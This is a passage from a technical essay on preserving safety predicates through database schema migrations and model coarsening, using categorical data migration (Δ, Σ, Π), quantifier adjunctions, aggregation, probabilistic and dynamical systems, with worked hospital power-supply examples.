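For example, suppose that every unit is rated 50, so that nothing is inconsistent, and that the wards form rings. Each ward has a mains unit and a backup, and each unit feeds two neighbouring wards. One hospital has a single ring of 200 wards, and another has two rings of 100. Σ gives the first hospital one supply and the second two. However, the surroundings of any ward look the same in both hospitals, because the ring continues for a long way on both sides. By a standard result of logic, if the rings are long enough compared with the number of quantifiers in a first-order sentence, that sentence can't be true of one arrangement and false of the other. Any first-order sentence an engineer proposes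 as the translation of "there is at most one supply" therefore gives the wrong answer for at least one hospital in some such pair.

A program can still find the merged supplies by following links until nothing changes. But nobody can write the translated predicate in the language engineers used for the original, and tools that prove first-order statements can't take it as input.

Merging also affects predicates that are subsets of rows, such as a list of approved units. Suppose a hospital has two units with the same rating, m1 and b1, and one ward that uses both. An inspector has approved both units, so the list of approved units is a state with two rows and no wards, which is a subset of the hospital. After Σ is applied, the list of approved supplies is longer than the list of all supplies. Σ turns the approved list into two supplies because nothing in it connects the units, but it turns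 the hospital into one supply because the ward connects them.

Δ and Π don't have this problem because both turn a subset into a subset. Σ doesn't have it either when it only unites tables. If the mapping merges rows, it is safer to migrate the whole state first and then work out the approved rows.

### Units listed twice

Splitting a table by kind assumes that each thing has only one kind. Suppose a battery bank rated 8 is the mains supply for one ward and the backup for another, and the engineers have entered it in both tables, as m2 and b3. The old Supply table will then list the battery bank twice, even if Σ only unites the tables.

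Double listing doesn't affect the predicate "every supply is rated at least 5". But the predicate "there are two different supplies rated at least 5" would be true of a hospital that has only the battery bank. Redundancy requirements usually have this form, so double listing can make a single point of failure look like two independent units.

The remedy is an overlap table, here called Dual, with one row for each unit that appears in both tables. One column points to the unit's row in Mains and another to its row in Backup. The mapping sends Dual to Supply and both columns to the path of length zero, so Σ merges the two entries, as it did for a frog in Schultz and Wisnesky's amphibian example. If someone has typed 8 for a unit in one table and 3 in the other, the merge makes the instance inconsistent, which here exposes a real error in the data.

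With an overlap table, the mapping is no longer a discrete opfibration, so the rewriting by cases must change. Equality between a mains row and a backup row, which was always false before, becomes "some row of Dual points to both". This condition is exact as long as no unit appears in two rows of Dual. Otherwise the merges can form chains again.

The same remedy doesn't work for the duplicated wards. An overlap table that linked "w1 on mains" with "w1 on backup" would merge the two ward rows and therefore their two supplies, which brings back the contradiction 50 = 10. With the old schema, the engineers can avoid the contradiction or count the wards correctly, but not both.

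### When the new data leave a gap

Even when Σ merges nothing, it may have to fill cells for which the new model has no data. Suppose the new Backup table has no rating column and records only how many hours the fuel will last. With Ward split as before, Σ gives the following result.

| Row of the old Ward table | Rating | Is it at least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 on mains | 50 | Yes |
| w1 on backup | null | Undecided |
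| w2 on mains | 50 | Yes |
| w2 on backup | null | Undecided |

The old predicate is neither true nor false here. Data exchange, the study of moving relational data between schemas, which Fagin and colleagues developed, also uses nulls to stand in for missing values. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022) computes Σ with the chase, a database procedure that keeps adding what the rules require and creates labelled nulls along the way.

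Theorists of data exchange look for certain answers, which *Querying Incomplete Data over Extended ER Schemata* (2010) defines as those true in every database that contains the given data and satisfies the rules. *Universal (and Existential) Nulls* (2018) gives a version of a well-known theorem that, for positive queries, these answers can be computed by treating each null as an ordinary value, running the query, and discarding any answer that contains a null.

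As before, a safety monitor's test should fail when a rating is unknown. A query for wards with a supply rated below 5 has no certain answers here, so a monitor that only looks for violations would report none. The certain answers to a query for wards with a supply rated at least 5 are the two rows on mains, and the monitor can treat every other row as a failure.

The standard definition must also be adjusted to apply to a universal predicate. It assumes an open world, in which the data are correct but may be incomplete. Then "every ward's supply is rated at least 5" is never certain, even if all the ratings are known, because a larger database could include another ward with a supply rated below 5. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (2011) covers such queries, where extra data can remove an answer. For the hospital, a reasonable choice is to fix the list of wards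 and let only the nulls vary. The predicate then counts as true if it holds however the nulls are filled in.

That is still stronger than what one can derive from the equations in an instance. If r is a null, "r is at least 5 or r is less than 20" holds for every number, so it is certain. But atLeast(r, 5) and atLeast(r, 20) are both unknown, so a method that only works with known values would leave the sentence undecided. This error leads to extra checks but never to a false pass.

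Filling in nulls can't repair every problem. *Querying Incomplete Data over Extended ER Schemata* makes an exception for violations of key dependencies (rules that some columns determine a whole row), because adding data doesn't remove them. Similarly, no choice of values for the nulls removes the contradiction 50 = 10.

Shrinking a result to its core, as is common in data exchange, can also remove rows that the predicate needs to check. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* defines a core as a state that has no homomorphism to a smaller part of itself. Suppose the old Ward table has two rows, one with a supply rated 10 and one with a supply of unknown rating. Row identifiers in a functorial database behave like labelled nulls, as Spivak and Wisnesky point out, so a homomorphism can send the second ward to the first and the unknown rating to 10. The core then contains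 only the first ward, and the predicate passes. Adding a name column with a distinct text value for each ward prevents this, because a homomorphism must preserve the names.

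## Carrying a predicate when variables are merged

A revision can also merge things that the old model kept apart. Suppose the old hospital model has a Mains table and a Backup table, and the engineers replace them with a single Supply table that doesn't record which units are backups. Leave the wards out, to keep the example small. The old safety predicate is

there is at least one mains unit and at least one backup unit.

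The obvious mapping runs from the old schema to the new one and sends both tables to Supply. The renaming rule turns the predicate into "there is a supply, and there is a supply", which a hospital with one supply satisfies. Δ gives the same answer, because it copies every supply into both old tables. A hospital with a single generator therefore passes a test meant to guarantee a second source of power.

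The renaming rule is still correct. It guarantees only that the renamed predicate agrees with the old predicate on Δ(J), and both are true here. But the hospital was never in the state that Δ(J) describes. Δ(J) has one mains unit and one backup, and merging those would have given two supplies.

### What the old state could have been

A better question is which old states could have produced the new one. Each supply was either a mains unit or a backup, so n supplies could have come from any of 2ⁿ old states. The predicate fails only if they were all mains units or all backups, so for n ≥ 1, 2ⁿ − 2 of the old states satisfy it.

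| Supplies | Possible old states | Old states that satisfy the predicate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 |

With two or more supplies, a safe old state and an unsafe one can map to the same new state, so no condition on the new state can distinguish them, in first-order logic or any other language.

The counts of safe states don't justify accepting ten supplies, because they are not probabilities. Of the 1,024 old states, 1,022 are safe, but if we count only how many units were of each kind, 9 of 11 possibilities are safe. Neither ratio is the probability that a hospital avoided buying ten mains units and no backups.

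The engineers can fix this by adding a true-or-false column, isBackup, to Supply and, before the merge, to both old tables. They fill it with false in Mains and true in Backup, and Σ copies the values across. They should enter these values as data, not as equations in the old schema. The equation "isBackup is false for every mains unit" would translate to "isBackup is false for every supply", which the new schema doesn't imply, so the mapping would be invalid. They also have to restate the predicate as "there is a mains unit with isBackup false and a backup unit with isBackup true". Renaming then gives "there is a supply with isBackup false and a supply with isBackup true", which is the right test.

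### Merged quantities and their fibres

Merging numbers raises the same problem. Suppose two cables bring power into the hospital, and the old model records the load on each as a whole number of kilowatts from 0 to 10. Each cable is safe up to 8 kilowatts, so 9 × 9 = 81 of the 11 × 11 = 121 states are safe. The new model records only the total load.

The map q sends an old state to its new state, so q(3, 6) = 9. The fibre of a new state is the set of all old states that q sends to it. The fibre of 9 has ten states, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Eight are safe, but (0, 9) and (9, 0) are not.

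There are two natural ways to push the old predicate P forward along q. Melliès and Zeilberger (2016), in *A bifibrational reconstruction of Lawvere's presheaf hyperdoctrine*, give the formulas for any function between sets. In the notation used here they are:

some(P) = the new states t such that there is an old state x with q(x) = t and x in P

every(P) = the new states t such that, for every old state x, if q(x) = t then x is in P

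When q drops a variable, some(P) and every(P) are the ordinary quantifiers of logic. If the new model kept only the first cable's load, a, then some(P) would mean "there is a load b on the second cable such that (a, b) is safe", and every(P) would mean "for every load b, (a, b) is safe". *Quantifier completions, choice principles and applications* (2020) describes this case in terms of fibres, where "every" requires the fibre to lie inside P and "some" requires only that the fibre and P overlap.

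The safe states have total loads from 0 to 16, so the "some" version allows totals up to 16. The "every" version is easier to work out from the unsafe states. *When Lawvere meets Peirce* (2024) uses the identity that "every" is the same as "not some not", which here means that a total fails the "every" version exactly when some unsafe state has that total. An unsafe state has a load of 9 or 10 on at least one cable, and such states produce every total from 9 to 20. The "every" version therefore allows totals up to 8.

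| Version | Totals allowed | Old states allowed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every" | 0 to 8 | 45 | Refuses 36 safe states |
| "Some" | 0 to 16 | 111 | Allows 30 unsafe states |

The 36 refused states include (5, 5), where both cables are well below their load limits. The 30 wrongly allowed states include (10, 0), which overloads a cable.

### Σ and Π cut down to true and false

The two versions are simplified forms of Σ and Π. We can represent the 121 old states by a schema with one table for each state and no columns. A table has one row if its state is safe and is empty otherwise. A second schema has one table for each total, and q is a schema mapping that sends, for example, the table for (3, 6) to the table for 9. Since there are no columns, Σ combines the tables in each fibre without merging rows, and Π lists the ways to choose one row from each table in the fibre.

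| Total | Old states in the fibre | Rows that Σ gives | Rows that Π gives | "Some" | "Every" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9, all safe | 9 | 1 | True | True |
| 9 | 10, of which 8 are safe | 8 | 0 | True | False |
| 16 | 5, of which 1 is safe | 1 | 0 | True | False |
| 17 | 4, none safe | 0 | 0 | False | False |

Π gives no rows for a total of 9 because each of its rows needs one row from every one of the ten tables, and two of them are empty. If we replace "has at least one row" by true and "has no rows" by false, Σ becomes "some" and Π becomes "every". Δ goes the other way and gives the table for (3, 6) the same rows as the table for 9. In logic this is substitution, which tests a condition on totals at q(3, 6).

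Lawvere's *Adjointness in Foundations* (1969) introduced this treatment of quantifiers, with "some" as the left adjoint of substitution and "every" as its right adjoint. In one of his examples, the conditions are functors from finite categories to finite sets, and substitution is composition of functors. He remarks that quantification must then consist of generalised limits and colimits, which are the formulas behind Π and Σ. The three migration functors were therefore available in logic some forty years before Spivak applied them to databases. Spivak and Wisnesky acknowledge the connection and quote the slogan "quantification is adjoint to substitution".

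Another of Lawvere's examples allows several rows for each state and treats each row as a proof that the condition holds there. Suppose that inspectors have issued two certificates for every safe state. For a total of 8, Σ gives 18 rows, each naming a state and one of its certificates. Π gives 2⁹ = 512 rows, each a choice of one certificate for every one of the nine states. Both answers are still "true". Lawvere shows that, given the axiom of choice, reducing the rows to true or false before quantifying gives the same result as reducing them after. The axiom matters only for infinite fibres, where a row of Π requires choosing a proof for infinitely many states at once.

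Reducing Σ to true or false loses useful information. For a total of 16, Σ has a single row, from the state (8, 8). An engineer who sees only "true" would not learn that the total is safe in just one of five possible cases.

### What each version guarantees

Let N be any condition on totals that an engineer might propose as the new predicate. The two adjunctions say:

- every state in P has a total in N if and only if some(P) implies N;
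- every old state with a total in N is in P if and only if N implies every(P).

The statement about every(P) holds because both sides mean that, for each total in N, every state in its fibre is safe. The statement about some(P) holds because both sides mean that N contains the total of each safe state.

A condition never lets an unsafe old state through exactly when it is at least as strict as the "every" version. The "every" version is therefore the most permissive condition that makes no such error, and an engineer who wants fewer than 36 false alarms without letting unsafe states through has to change the model. The "some" version is the strictest condition that never refuses a safe old state. Because predicates are ranked here by implication, unlike states, which are ranked by homomorphisms, the best approximation from the cautious side is a safety guarantee.

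This guarantee survives a series of merges if the engineers use "every" each time. Lawvere notes that quantifying along one map and then another gives the same result as quantifying along their composite. Mixing "every" with "some" can break the guarantee. Suppose one team translates the predicate to totals with "every", which allows 0 to 8. Another team then rounds totals up to a multiple of 10 and uses "some". The rounded value 10 covers totals from 1 to 10, and it passes because some of those totals passed. The final predicate allows (10, 0), which is unsafe, and refuses (8, 8), which is safe.

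The same guarantee holds when the link between old and new states is not a function, because Melliès and Zeilberger define both operations for relations as well. Suppose the meter for the total load can be wrong by 1 in either direction. A reading of 8 could mean a total of 7, 8 or 9, and a total of 9 is not always safe, so the "every" version allows readings only up to 7.

### When a merge loses nothing

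Suppose the new model keeps the larger of the two loads instead of their sum. The fibre of 8 contains 17 states, such as (8, 0) and (3, 8), all safe. The fibres of 9 and 10 contain 19 and 21 states, all unsafe. Both versions of the predicate therefore allow values up to 8, which gives back exactly the original 81 safe states.

A merge loses no information about a predicate exactly when each fibre is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If this holds, "some" and "every" agree on every new state that has an old counterpart, and reading either one back on the old states gives the original predicate. If it fails, some fibre contains both a safe state and an unsafe one. Any condition on the new state gives the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

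Here are several ways to merge the two loads, with the same limit of 8 on each cable.

| What the new model keeps | Old states that "every" allows | Safe states it refuses | Old states that "some" allows | Unsafe states it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 45 | 36 | 111 | 30 |
| First load only | 0 | 81 | 99 | 18 |
| Smaller load | 0 | 81 | 117 | 36 |
| Larger load | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Larger load, rounded up to a multiple of 5 | 36 | 45 | 121 | 40 |
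| Larger load, rounded up to a multiple of 4 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

Rounding loads up to a multiple of 4 is harmless only because the safe limit, 8, is a multiple of 4. If the limit dropped to 7, the rounded value 8 would cover loads from 5 to 8, some safe and some unsafe. Whether a merge is lossless therefore depends on the predicate as well as the map, so engineers have to repeat the check for each predicate they want to keep.

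The check is a search for two old states, one safe and one unsafe, with the same image under q, and it requires no data. For the sum, (4, 5) and (9, 0) are such a pair. A pair like this is also easy to discuss with someone who knows the hospital, since the question is whether the new model should be able to tell the two situations apart.

The same problem arises in learned world models. Many of them compress a robot's observations, such as camera images, into a short list of numbers called the latent state. A latent safety filter uses this state to intervene when the robot's planned action looks dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that when safe and unsafe transitions fall into the same cell of the latent space, a filter that blocks the unsafe ones must also block the safe ones. The paper measures the share of safe transitions whose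 cell also contains an unsafe one. The corresponding share for the sum of the loads is 36 out of 81, or 44%. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate safety encoder has the lowest overlap, and its filter blocks the fewest safe actions. However, a learned filter only approximates the "every" version, and according to the paper it can still allow an action that leads to a failure.

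Safe control in latent space generally assumes that the latent state contains the information the safety condition needs. Experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) show that the resulting policies can be unsafe when it doesn't. Learning a latent state that lacks this information is the counterpart of keeping the first load and dropping the second.

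### Adding a column to repair a merge

If a merge produces mixed fibres, which contain both safe and unsafe states, engineers can split them by keeping more information. For the sum, the fibres of the eight totals from 9 to 16 are mixed. The smallest repair is to add a true-or-false column that records whether the old state was safe. This splits each mixed fibre in two, so the new model distinguishes 29 states instead of 21, and the merge no longer loses any information about safety.

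They could instead keep the larger load alongside the sum. This distinguishes 66 states, because the two numbers determine both loads but not which cable carries which. It takes more storage than the true-or-false column, but it still gives the correct answer if the limit drops from 8 to 7. The column no longer does, because (8, 0) and (4, 4) have the same total and both carry the value true, though only (4, 4) meets the new limit.

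### Translating one clause at a time

A long predicate is easier to translate in pieces, but the "every" and "some" versions can be split in different places. Fong and Spivak prove that right adjoints preserve meets and left adjoints preserve joins. For predicates, a meet is "and" and a join is "or". The "every" version of "A and B" is therefore the "every" version of A joined by "and" to the "every" version of B. The "some" version can be split at an "or", but splitting it at an "and" can give a predicate that is too loose.

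The "some" version of the clause "the first load is at most 8" allows totals up to 18, because (8, 10) satisfies the clause. The clause about the second load gives the same limit, so joining the translated clauses with "and" also allows totals up to 18. The "some" version of the whole predicate allows totals only up to 16. For a total of 17, (8, 9) satisfies the first clause and (9, 8) satisfies the second, but no state with that total satisfies both.

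The same thing happens with the merged supplies. A hospital's only supply could have been a mains unit or a backup, but not both. Joining the two clauses with "and" still lets the hospital pass, which is the same wrong answer that Δ gave. The next table compares Δ with the two pushforwards for four predicates about mains and backup units, assuming that the new model keeps the ratings but not the kinds.

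| Old predicate | Δ | "Some" | "Every" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mains unit and at least one backup | At least one supply | At least two supplies | Never true |
| At least two units in all | At least one supply | At least two supplies | At least two supplies |
| Every mains unit is rated at least 50 and every backup at least 5 | All supplies rated at least 50 | All supplies rated at least 5 | All supplies rated at least 50 |
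| Every unit is rated at least 5 | All supplies rated at least 5 | All supplies rated at least 5 | All supplies rated at least 5 |

The merge loses nothing for the predicate that requires two units in all, since that predicate depends only on the number of supplies. Δ still gives the wrong answer, because it counts a single supply twice, as a mains unit and as a backup. For the two predicates about ratings, Δ agrees with the "every" version, since listing a unit in both tables only adds requirements on that unit. Copying is therefore mainly a danger for predicates that require something to exist, such as redundancy requirements.

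### New states with no old counterpart

The "every" version allows totals that no old state could produce. Suppose the total load column can hold any whole number, and someone enters 25. No two loads from 0 to 10 add up to 25, so its fibre is empty. The condition "every old state in the fibre is safe" is then true because there are no old states to violate it, so a total of 25 is allowed. Fong and Spivak make the same point about apples in buckets, where the buckets whose apples all come from a chosen set include the empty ones. In the version with tables, Π gives the table for 25 one row, because there is exactly one way to choose nothing from no tables. A hospital with no wards passed under Π because of a similar vacuous truth.

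The guarantee for the "every" version doesn't exclude this case, because it only concerns old states and no old state has a total of 25. A real hospital can reach that total, however, if it installs a third cable or if a load goes above 10. The remedy is to require both versions at once:

t is allowed if some old state in its fibre is safe and every old state in its fibre is safe.

For the total load, this version allows only 0 to 8. It agrees with the "every" version on all 121 old states, so it keeps the guarantee, but it rejects every total that the old model couldn't produce. This may be stricter than the engineers want, since a hospital with a third cable might carry 25 kilowatts safely. In that case they need a new predicate for the new states, because the old one doesn't cover them.

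Requiring both versions catches only the new states outside the range of q. Suppose the third cable is thin and can carry only 2 kilowatts. A total of 6 kilowatts passes both versions because all seven old states in its fibre are safe, yet all 6 kilowatts could be running through the thin cable. Because q was defined on a hospital with two cables, a calculation that uses only q can't show that there is now a third.

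## Totals, probabilities and behaviour over time

Real models also add up quantities over many rows, include probabilities, change over time, and contain approximate measurements. A plain schema mapping handles none of these features, so each one needs extra structure before the mapping can carry a safety predicate that depends on it from one model to another.

### Totals

Suppose the new hospital model gives each ward a load in kilowatts, and the safety predicate is

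the wards on each mains unit draw at most 100 kilowatts in total.

A mapping could carry this total if some expression at a mains unit gave its value, but none does. The mainFeed column runs from wards to units, so no path leads from a unit back to its wards. An expression also contains a fixed number of plus signs, so it can't sum over a varying number of wards.

The migration functors can't produce the total either. Suppose some sequence of Δ, Σ and Π steps turned every state of the hospital into a table of mains units, each with its name and total load. Wards w1 and w2 draw 40 and 30 kilowatts from m1, so the total for m1 is 70. Adding ward w3, which draws 20 kilowatts from m1, raises the true total to 90. But a homomorphism from the old state to the larger one sends each row to itself, and functors turn homomorphisms into homomorphisms. A homomorphism can't change a data value, so the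 total for m1 in the table would still have to be 70.

Σ can add up the wards if someone first arranges them in a list. Each ward gets a column, next, that points to the following ward, and the list ends in a dummy ward with a load of 0 that points to itself. The new schema adds a column called running, a rule that the dummy's running total is 0, and the equation

w.running = plus(w.load, w.next.running).

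Σ then derives a running total for every ward. This is consistent with the argument above, because adding a ward in the middle of the list changes a next cell, and adding one at the head puts the final total in a new row. But someone has to keep the list complete, because a ward left off it adds nothing to the total.

*Functorial aggregation* (2021), by Spivak, Garner and Fairbanks, adds totals to the theory as a separate operation alongside queries. Each table gets a commutative monoid, which is a set of values with an operation that combines them in any order and has a neutral element, such as addition with 0. If all the tables are finite, every column has an aggregation map. For mainFeed, this map sends each mains unit to the combined load of the wards that point to it (its fibre). A unit with no wards gets the neutral element.

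These totals compose along paths. Suppose w3 draws its 20 kilowatts from a second unit, m2, and both units are in the north building.

| | m1 | m2 | North building, from the units | North building, from the wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total load | 70 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Average load | 35 | 20 | 27.5 | 30 |

The totals agree because the building's fibre of wards is the disjoint union of the two units' fibres. Averaging the two units' averages may not give the building's average, because it doesn't weight each unit by its number of wards. The usual remedy is to store (sum, count) pairs, which form a commutative monoid, and divide at the end.

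When totals are available, the renaming rule extends to them, provided the tables are finite and both models use the same operation. Δ copies rows and cells unchanged, so the same wards point to the same supply with the same loads on both sides, and the old total in Δ(J) equals the renamed total in J. If Σ only unites tables, the total over the united table is the sum of the totals over the parts, but if Σ merges rows, the total counts the merged rows once. CQL's website, *Categorical Databases*, lists a supplement on aggregation to Schultz and Wisnesky's *Algebraic Data Integration*.

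### Double counting

A total can be wrong even though every row in the table is right. The repair that split each ward into "ward on mains" and "ward on backup" lists every ward twice. If w1 and w2 draw 40 and 30 kilowatts, the total load in the combined Ward table is 140 instead of 70, which exceeds a limit of 100 and raises a false alarm.

Double counting is more dangerous when the total measures capacity. Suppose the hospital needs at least 80 kilowatts of mains capacity. Its only mains unit, m1, is rated at 50, so the hospital fails the requirement. An engineer who adds up w.mainFeed.rating over the wards counts m1 once for w1 and once for w2, gets 100, and wrongly concludes that the hospital meets it.

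Karayannidis (2026), in *Grain Theory*, traces such errors to a change in the grain of the data, the level of detail that each row represents. Formally, the grain of an ordinary table is a smallest set of columns that identifies each row. In his main example, one sales table has a row for each customer, channel and date, and another has a row for each customer, product and date. A report joins them on customer and date and adds up revenue and units sold. If a customer bought three products through two channels on one day, the join produces six rows, so each channel's revenue counts three times and each product's units count twice. With one channel and one product, the join gives one row and the right totals, so tests on small samples miss the error.

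The grain of the joined table follows from a rule that needs no data:

grain of the join = grain of one table, together with the grain of the other minus the columns they join on.

For the sales tables, this gives a grain of customer, channel, date and product, which is finer than that of either input. Karayannidis's algorithm applies rules of this kind through a whole pipeline and compares the result with the grain the designer declared. A finer result means duplicated rows, and a coarser one means lost detail. The check takes time proportional to the size of the pipeline. He also tested the join rule against PostgreSQL in 22,303 configurations and found no violations. Among the standard relational operations, only joins can make the grain finer. Π generalises joins, so it is the migration functor whose output grain most needs checking.

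A person has to choose the declared grain, because the same columns can describe different things. Karayannidis describes a real pipeline that received a full list of each order's lines every day. A query for the latest entry of each line kept lines that someone had since deleted, while a query for all lines on the latest list would have dropped them. The same mistake with a daily list of backup units would keep a removed generator in the data, and it would count towards a redundancy requirement. His theory doesn't cover rows that a join loses because a link is missing, or the rules of a particular business.

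### Probabilities

Chance can enter a model in two ways, and only one of them causes trouble. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each possible state of the hospital as a whole. Δ converts every new state J to an old one, so it also converts a distribution over new states to a distribution over old ones. For any old first-order predicate φ,

probability that Δ(J) satisfies φ = probability that J satisfies F(φ),

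because the renaming rule makes the two events consist of the same states J. A limit such as "the predicate fails with probability at most 0.001" therefore moves without loss.

The columns themselves can also be random. A ward's backupFeed cell might be b1 with probability 0.9 and b2 with probability 0.1. An instance is then a functor into a category whose arrows are random functions. Δ still works, since it only composes arrows, but the limits and colimits that Π and Σ need may not exist.

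The obstacle for Π is that separate probabilities don't determine a joint one. Suppose the mains and the backup each fail on a given day with probability 0.1. The probability that both fail is 0.01 if the failures are independent, 0.1 if they always happen together, and 0 if they never do. A categorical product would need one standard way to combine the two, from which all the others follow uniquely. We can't evaluate the predicate "the hospital has power with probability at least 0.95" until someone specifies how the failures depend on each other.

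Σ can still form disjoint unions, but it can't always merge. Suppose a row has two random columns that point to supplies. Column x gives a or b, each with probability ½, and column y gives c or d, each with probability ½. The new schema adds the equation x = y. If homomorphisms may also be random, Σ doesn't exist here, as a count shows:

1. Consider random yes/no labels on the supplies. Each label gives every supply a probability of "yes", and it respects the new equation if p(a) + p(b) = p(c) + p(d).
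2. These labels form a solid shape with six corners. One has "no" everywhere, one has "yes" everywhere, and four have "yes" on one of a and b and on one of c and d.
3. By the correspondence that defines Σ, these labels would match the random labels on Σ's own supplies one to one, and the match would preserve mixtures, so it would send corners to corners.
4. The labels on a table with k rows form a cube with 2ᵏ corners, and six is not a power of two. An infinite table would have infinitely many corners.

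So Σ can fail to exist for a model with random columns, even with only five rows (the row with the two columns and the four supplies), no infinite chains and one equation as the only rule.

### Invariants and commuting steps

A safety predicate usually has to hold tomorrow as well as today. Suppose the old model has a function f that gives the next state, and the new model has a function g that does the same. An invariant is a predicate that still holds after a step whenever it held before. Let r be a map from new states to old states. It commutes with the steps if

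r(g(y)) = f(r(y)) for every new state y.

If P is an invariant of the old model and r commutes with the steps, then "r(y) is in P" is an invariant of the new model. The proof takes three lines:

1. Suppose r(y) is in P. Then f(r(y)) is in P, because P is an invariant.
2. Since r(g(y)) = f(r(y)), r(g(y)) is in P.
3. So the new predicate holds of g(y), the next new state.

Therefore, if a new model starts in a state that satisfies the predicate, every later state satisfies it too. This theorem can also be stated in terms of instances. A model becomes a table with one row for each state and a column `next` that points to the following state. A map between two models that commutes with their steps is then a homomorphism between their tables.

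*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a blog post on which variables a predictive model should keep, gives an example of how commuting can fail. Someone draws coloured balls from an urn without replacement, and the coarser model keeps only the product of the numbers of blue and red balls drawn so far. Different draws can give the same product, such as 4.

| Blue | Red | Product now | Product after one more red ball |
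|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The product and the colour of the next ball do not determine the next product. If an engineer builds the coarser model from the middle row, a red ball takes the product from 4 to 6. With a safety limit of 6, the model predicts that the next red ball is safe, but that ball would take the product for an urn in the top row to 8. Keeping the two counts separately fixes this, because each count and the colour of the next ball determine that count's next value.

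A coarser step exists only if any two states that r maps to the same coarse state still map to the same coarse state after one step. Engineers can look for a pair that violates this, as they did for merged variables. The model must also keep enough information to express the safety predicate, because the condition alone doesn't make it useful. As the post points out, a model with no variables predicts its own next state perfectly.

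Safety doesn't require exact prediction. The coarser model could list every possible next value, so that after a red ball, 4 leads to 5, 6 or 8. The three-line proof still works if r(g(y)) is always on the list and P is an invariant for every listed value. However, this causes false alarms for urns in the other two rows.

In the other direction, the cautious translation of an invariant may not be an invariant. Suppose the two cables are each safe up to 8 kilowatts, and every hour the load on the less loaded cable grows by 1 until the total reaches 16. If both cables are safe, they stay safe, because below a total of 16 the smaller load is at most 7. The next total depends only on the current total, so the map to totals commutes with the steps. But the cautious "every" version of the predicate allows totals from 0 to 8, and a total of 8 becomes 9 after an hour. The "some" version allows totals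 up to 16 and is an invariant, though it allows unsafe states.

In general, if P is an invariant of the finer model and r commutes with the steps, then some(P) is an invariant of the coarser one, because a safe state with the given total has a safe successor with the next total. But every(P) need not be an invariant, since the next total may also belong to unsafe states that no state in the current fibre reaches in one step. In the cable example, every total below 16 keeps rising, so the only invariant set of totals within 0 to 8 is the empty one. The hospital can therefore be proved safe in the finer model but not in the model of totals.

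### Replacing one moving model with another

Double Categorical Systems Theory studies models with both dynamics and connections to other models. In its double categories, one kind of arrow describes how systems plug together and the other describes maps between systems. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) include refinements, coarse-grainings and simulations among these maps, and say that a theory needs them to handle model surrogacy, the use of one model in place of another. Some earlier approaches allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. Libkind and Myers also let maps change the interface, which matters when a revision renames or redefines what a component exposes. If the maps from the old components of a hospital model to their replacements are compatible with the wiring, they combine into a map from the old hospital model to the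 new one.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, add safety predicates to this framework. Their basic system is a Moore machine, which has a set of states, an output that depends on the current state, and an update that depends on the state and an input. A certificate for a machine consists of a predicate φ on states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, with two conditions:

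- if φ holds of the state and α holds of the input, then φ holds of the next state;
- if φ holds of the state, then γ holds of the output.

Suppose a generator's temperature stays at or below 90 degrees as long as its load is at most 50 kilowatts, and its alarm is off at those temperatures. A controller keeps the load at or below 50 kilowatts as long as the alarm is off. Each machine's certificate relies on the other machine's guarantee, but the argument isn't circular, because outputs depend only on current states. If both predicates hold now, both outputs meet their guarantees, so both inputs meet their assumptions and both predicates hold at the next step. Capucci and Myers prove in general that certified machines connected by a certified wiring form a certified machine.

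They also prove a replacement rule, which is the invariant theorem with inputs and outputs added. If a coarser machine has a certificate, and a map from a finer machine to the coarser one commutes with the dynamics, then substituting the map into the certificate gives a certificate for the finer machine. Suppose the engineers refine the generator model to record three temperatures, and the map takes the highest. The new predicate is that the highest temperature is at most 90. The rule applies only if the highest temperature and the load determine the highest temperature at the next step, which may well be false for a real engine.

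The rule carries predicates from coarser machines to finer ones, as Δ does. It covers predicates on single states. Capucci and Myers plan to extend the work to predicates on whole histories, such as "whenever the mains fails, the backup eventually starts", and leave practical tools to future work. ARIA funded both authors.

When updates are random, the map between machines must meet a different condition. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) allows random updates but keeps the maps between machines deterministic. A map commutes if applying it to the random next state of the finer machine gives the same distribution as applying it to the current state and then taking a random step in the coarser machine. The invariant theorem then has a version with probabilities. If the coarser machine stays in P with probability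 at least 0.999 from every state in P, so does the finer one, because the two events have the same probability. The chance of leaving P within 30 steps is at most 30 × 0.001 = 0.03.

Lynch and colleagues also show that the trajectories of a machine correspond to maps into it from a clock, a machine that only marks time. For deterministic machines the clock is a counter. For random machines a counter would pick out only runs without randomness, so Lynch and colleagues instead use a clock that produces a growing stream of random seeds. Composing a trajectory of a finer machine with a map to a coarser one therefore gives a trajectory of the coarser machine. Their paper doesn't discuss Σ or Π. For systems that can have several possible next states but assign them no probabilities, *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) called how to adapt the theory an open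 question and built one version. It described the use of such models for safer AI as still hypothetical.

### Approximate mappings and margins

A functor must preserve equations between paths exactly, so a mapping that is off by a small amount is not a functor. Most real pairs of models agree only roughly. Suppose the old predicate requires a temperature of at most 80 degrees, and the new model's estimate can be wrong by up to 2 degrees either way. The new predicate must then require an estimate of at most 78, which guarantees a true temperature of at most 80. A higher threshold isn't safe, since an estimate of 79 allows a true value of 81.

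Once an engineer has chosen 78, Δ can carry it like any other constant in the new predicate. The 2-degree error figure comes from calibration or testing, not from the schemas or the mapping between them. A mapping that sends the old temperature to the estimate is valid whether the error is 2 degrees or 20.

Margins also grow when a predicate uses many values. If ten wards each report a load that may be 2 kilowatts too low, a limit of 100 kilowatts on the total must drop to 80. With n wards it must drop to 100 − 2n, so the threshold depends on the number of rows.

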